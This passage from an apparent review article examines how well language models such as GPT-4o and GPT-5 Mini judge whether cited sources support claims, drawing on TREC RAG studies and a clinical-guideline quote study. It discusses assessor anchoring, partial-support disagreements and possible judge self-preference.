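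Thakur and colleagues put more weight on how the judge ranked the 45 systems. GPT-4o's ranking was close to the assessors', with a Kendall's τ above 0.79 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Individual mistakes matter less when a score averages hundreds of verdicts, so this result is more useful to people comparing search tools than to a reviewer, who has to decide about one citation at a time.

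### Assessors who saw the verdict first

For the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Agreement rose to 72%, and kappa to about 0.57. The increase was largest for the middle label:

| GPT-4o's label | Assessor agreed, from scratch | Assessor agreed, after seeing the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 84% |
| Partial | 33% | 59% |
| Full | 66% | 76% |

Some of this is probably deference. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites several experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to conform to it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. Tired assessors may also start to approve labels without much scrutiny. But seeing a label can also help assessors if it prompts them to reread a passage they had read carelessly. The assessors didn't accept every label, either. They changed "full" to "none" for 6.3% of pairs, about as often as human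 and model had reached those opposite verdicts independently.

The two conditions also used different questions, so the 16-point rise cannot be attributed to influence alone. GPT-4o distributed its labels similarly in both, which makes it less likely that the second set was much easier. A better test would give both groups the same pairs or, as *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests, deliberately insert wrong labels and count how many the assessors correct.

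This matters for any study that validates a checker by asking people to approve its verdicts. Mocan and colleagues avoided the problem for RefVerifier's verdicts by hiding them from their annotator. But in normal use, a reviewer sees the tool's verdict first, so if the tool is wrong about a borderline citation, the reviewer may make the same mistake.

### What an independent judge decided

Thakur and colleagues then took 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed, and had another person label them from scratch.

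| How the assessor had worked | Independent judge matched GPT-4o | Matched the assessor | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| After seeing GPT-4o's label | 52% | 37% | 11% |

The second row is more surprising. These assessors had seen GPT-4o's label and overruled it, yet the independent judge still agreed with GPT-4o more often than with them.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that models can be a reliable alternative to human assessors. Their result shows at least that the assessors' labels are a poor gold standard. If the independent judge had accepted every label that GPT-4o and the assessors shared, the judge would have agreed with GPT-4o on about 78% of the from-scratch pairs and with the assessors on about 70%. Both figures are probably too high, because GPT-4o and an assessor can make the same mistake.

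But the independent judge was only one more person, and was more lenient than both GPT-4o and the assessors. The judge marked half of the disputed pairs as fully supported, while GPT-4o marked about half as partially supported and the assessors marked 47% as unsupported. GPT-4o was therefore too lenient by the assessors' standard and too strict by the judge's, on the same pairs and with the same labels. A study with only one human reader per pair can't separate a model's bias from the reader's.

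The assessors and GPT-4o made different mistakes. Assessors overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. For example, one assessor chose "no support" for a statement that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave those ages. Assessors also accepted some sentences that the passage did not support, perhaps because they already knew or believed the fact. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, treated "police" and "security specialists" as the same, or gave "partial support" to a passage that only shared the sentence's theme. This last error would be a problem with scholarly references, which are often on the right topic without containing the claim.

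### Newer judges

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round with the same three labels as the first, in which the open model GPT-OSS 120B judged alongside the human assessors.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to scholarly citation. It examines a benchmark that scores reports written by AI research tools on computer science questions, with papers as the sources. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether the citations fully support each claim. It sees only the excerpts that the research tools supply, so it can't detect when the rest of a paper contradicts them. If it has only a source's title, the citation can earn half credit. Developers often validate such benchmarks by asking experts which reports they prefer. In this study, the experts agreed with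 one another on 55% of these preferences, and the benchmark's scores agreed with the experts' preferences on 52%. Neither figure measures how well the model judges citations, and Hwang and colleagues conclude that experts need to label citation support and the other criteria separately.

Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, needed labels for 25,032 pairs of report sentences and news articles in four languages. An error in assigning the work left 7,961 pairs unlabelled, so they used GPT-5 Mini to label those. On 1,000 pairs that assessors had already labelled, split evenly between the two verdicts, the model's precision and recall were both about 0.81. This is similar to the agreement the organisers found when they rechecked a few of the assessors' labels.

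Lawrie and colleagues describe GPT-5 Mini as very strict, because the systems' scores were almost the same as if every missing pair were unsupported. Their own test casts some doubt on this, since equal precision and recall for a label mean that the model used the label as often as the assessors did. The missing pairs may have contained more bad citations than the test sample. The older Llama 3 70B, which scored the same reports automatically, was clearly generous. It counted 96% of one system's sentences as supported, compared with 56% under the mostly human labels.

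In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three current models judged claims from AI search. They agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with a second annotator, who had labelled different claims, on 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the category "overstated" to borderline cases.

The table puts the results on a common footing of two labels. For TREC 2024, it counts partial support as no support.

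| Study | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | GPT-4o | 74% |
| Lawrie and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini | about 81% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast | 80–95% |

Newer judges seem to agree with people more closely, but the tasks differ too much to attribute this to the models alone. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, classified citation failures along five dimensions and agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88. Three annotators labelled 200 samples for each dimension, and their agreement with one another was also above 0.8 on a similar scale. Even a weak model may be able to apply labels that people apply consistently.

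### Quotes alone, or the sections behind them

A judge's verdict also depends on who chose the evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 clinical questions and relevant sections from four medical guidelines. The models had to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, saw only the question, the claim and its quotes, and decided whether the quotes supported the claim fully, partially or not at all, or contradicted it.

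Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotes to 98.0% of its claims, but the judge found only 37.1% of them fully supported. One claim was that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The attached quote recommended the aspirin but did not include the 12-week starting point.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the guideline contained such details and that the answering model had quoted too little of it. They therefore had DeepSeek recheck the partially supported claims of this kind by searching all the sections the answering model had read for the missing evidence.

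| Answering model | Claims fully supported by their quotes | After the second look |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.9% | 38.6% |

For Claude Opus 5, the second look found the missing evidence for 316 claims, about nine in ten of the claims rechecked. Most of the gap between the stronger models came from how much they quoted. Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored low, partly because many of its claims had no genuine quote and were therefore not rechecked.

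The first column shows whether a reader can verify the claim from the quotes alone. The second shows whether the source supports the claim anywhere, which is what someone checking a scholarly citation needs to know. Like the judge in the first column, a checker that sees only excerpts may answer "partially supported" just because the excerpts were short.

The rates in the second column are probably somewhat too high, though. Only claims that had fallen short were rechecked, so the rates could only rise. If a quote seemed to support a claim but the next sentence of the guideline restricted it to certain patients, the claim passed and nobody rechecked it. The judge was also instructed to find supporting evidence, which may bias a model towards finding some.

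To validate the quotes-only judge, two of the study's authors labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's labels. Their kappa was 0.85 with each other, and 0.86 and 0.81 with the judge. This agreement is far higher than at TREC, but with so few cases each figure could be off by about 0.1, and people who helped to design a study may share an understanding of its labels that outsiders lack. The 70 cases also don't test the second look, where the judge had to search much longer texts.

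### What carries over to scholarly citations

The closest parallel between TREC and scientific papers is the difficulty with the middle label, partial support, which accounts for most of the disagreement between people and models in both. The TREC sources were only a paragraph long, so paywalls, tables and failed searches can't explain the disagreement there. Better access to full papers would therefore leave much of the uncertainty about borderline citations.

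Splitting statements before checking them removes some of it. If a sentence makes two claims and the source supports one, checking it whole gives "partial support", while SourceCheckup's method gives one supported and one unsupported statement. In the clinical study, the quotes fully supported 59% of Claude Opus 5's cited claims under 25 words, but only 28% of those with 35 words or more. Scholarly sentences are often long, and their citations don't show which words they cover, whereas the format of AI answers usually does.

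The agreement figures carry over less well to research papers. An AI system typically writes its answer from the passages it cites, so its wording tends to stay close to theirs. Researchers write more freely, and their references are many times longer than a TREC passage. A test on full papers hints at the difficulty, although it did not involve citation support. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three current AI tools 102 papers that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. All three tools recognised the 18 papers that deal with it in substance, but they also wrongly classed between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantive. A citation checker with the same tendency would accept a reference that only touches on the point.

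If the model judging an AI answer also wrote it, or learned from data similar to the writer's, it may accept the same false claim and treat the same vague passage as support for it. This risk is smaller for papers written by people. Some of the TREC answers came from systems with GPT-4o in their names, and GPT-4o judged them. Using a different company's model may not help much. On the disputed TREC pairs, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the human assessors (kappa 0.60 against −0.20 for the pairs labelled from scratch), so a second model's judgment is weaker evidence than a second person's.

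A judge does not always favour its own writing, however. When GPT-5-mini replaced DeepSeek as the judge in the clinical study, it found 77% of its own claims fully supported, where DeepSeek had found 79%. It lowered DeepSeek's score by five points, but lowered the scores of two Gemini models by nearly six. This suggests little favouritism, but comparing the judges can't reveal a mistake that both make. For scholarly citations, the risk will grow if authors draft their papers with the same models that journals use to check them.
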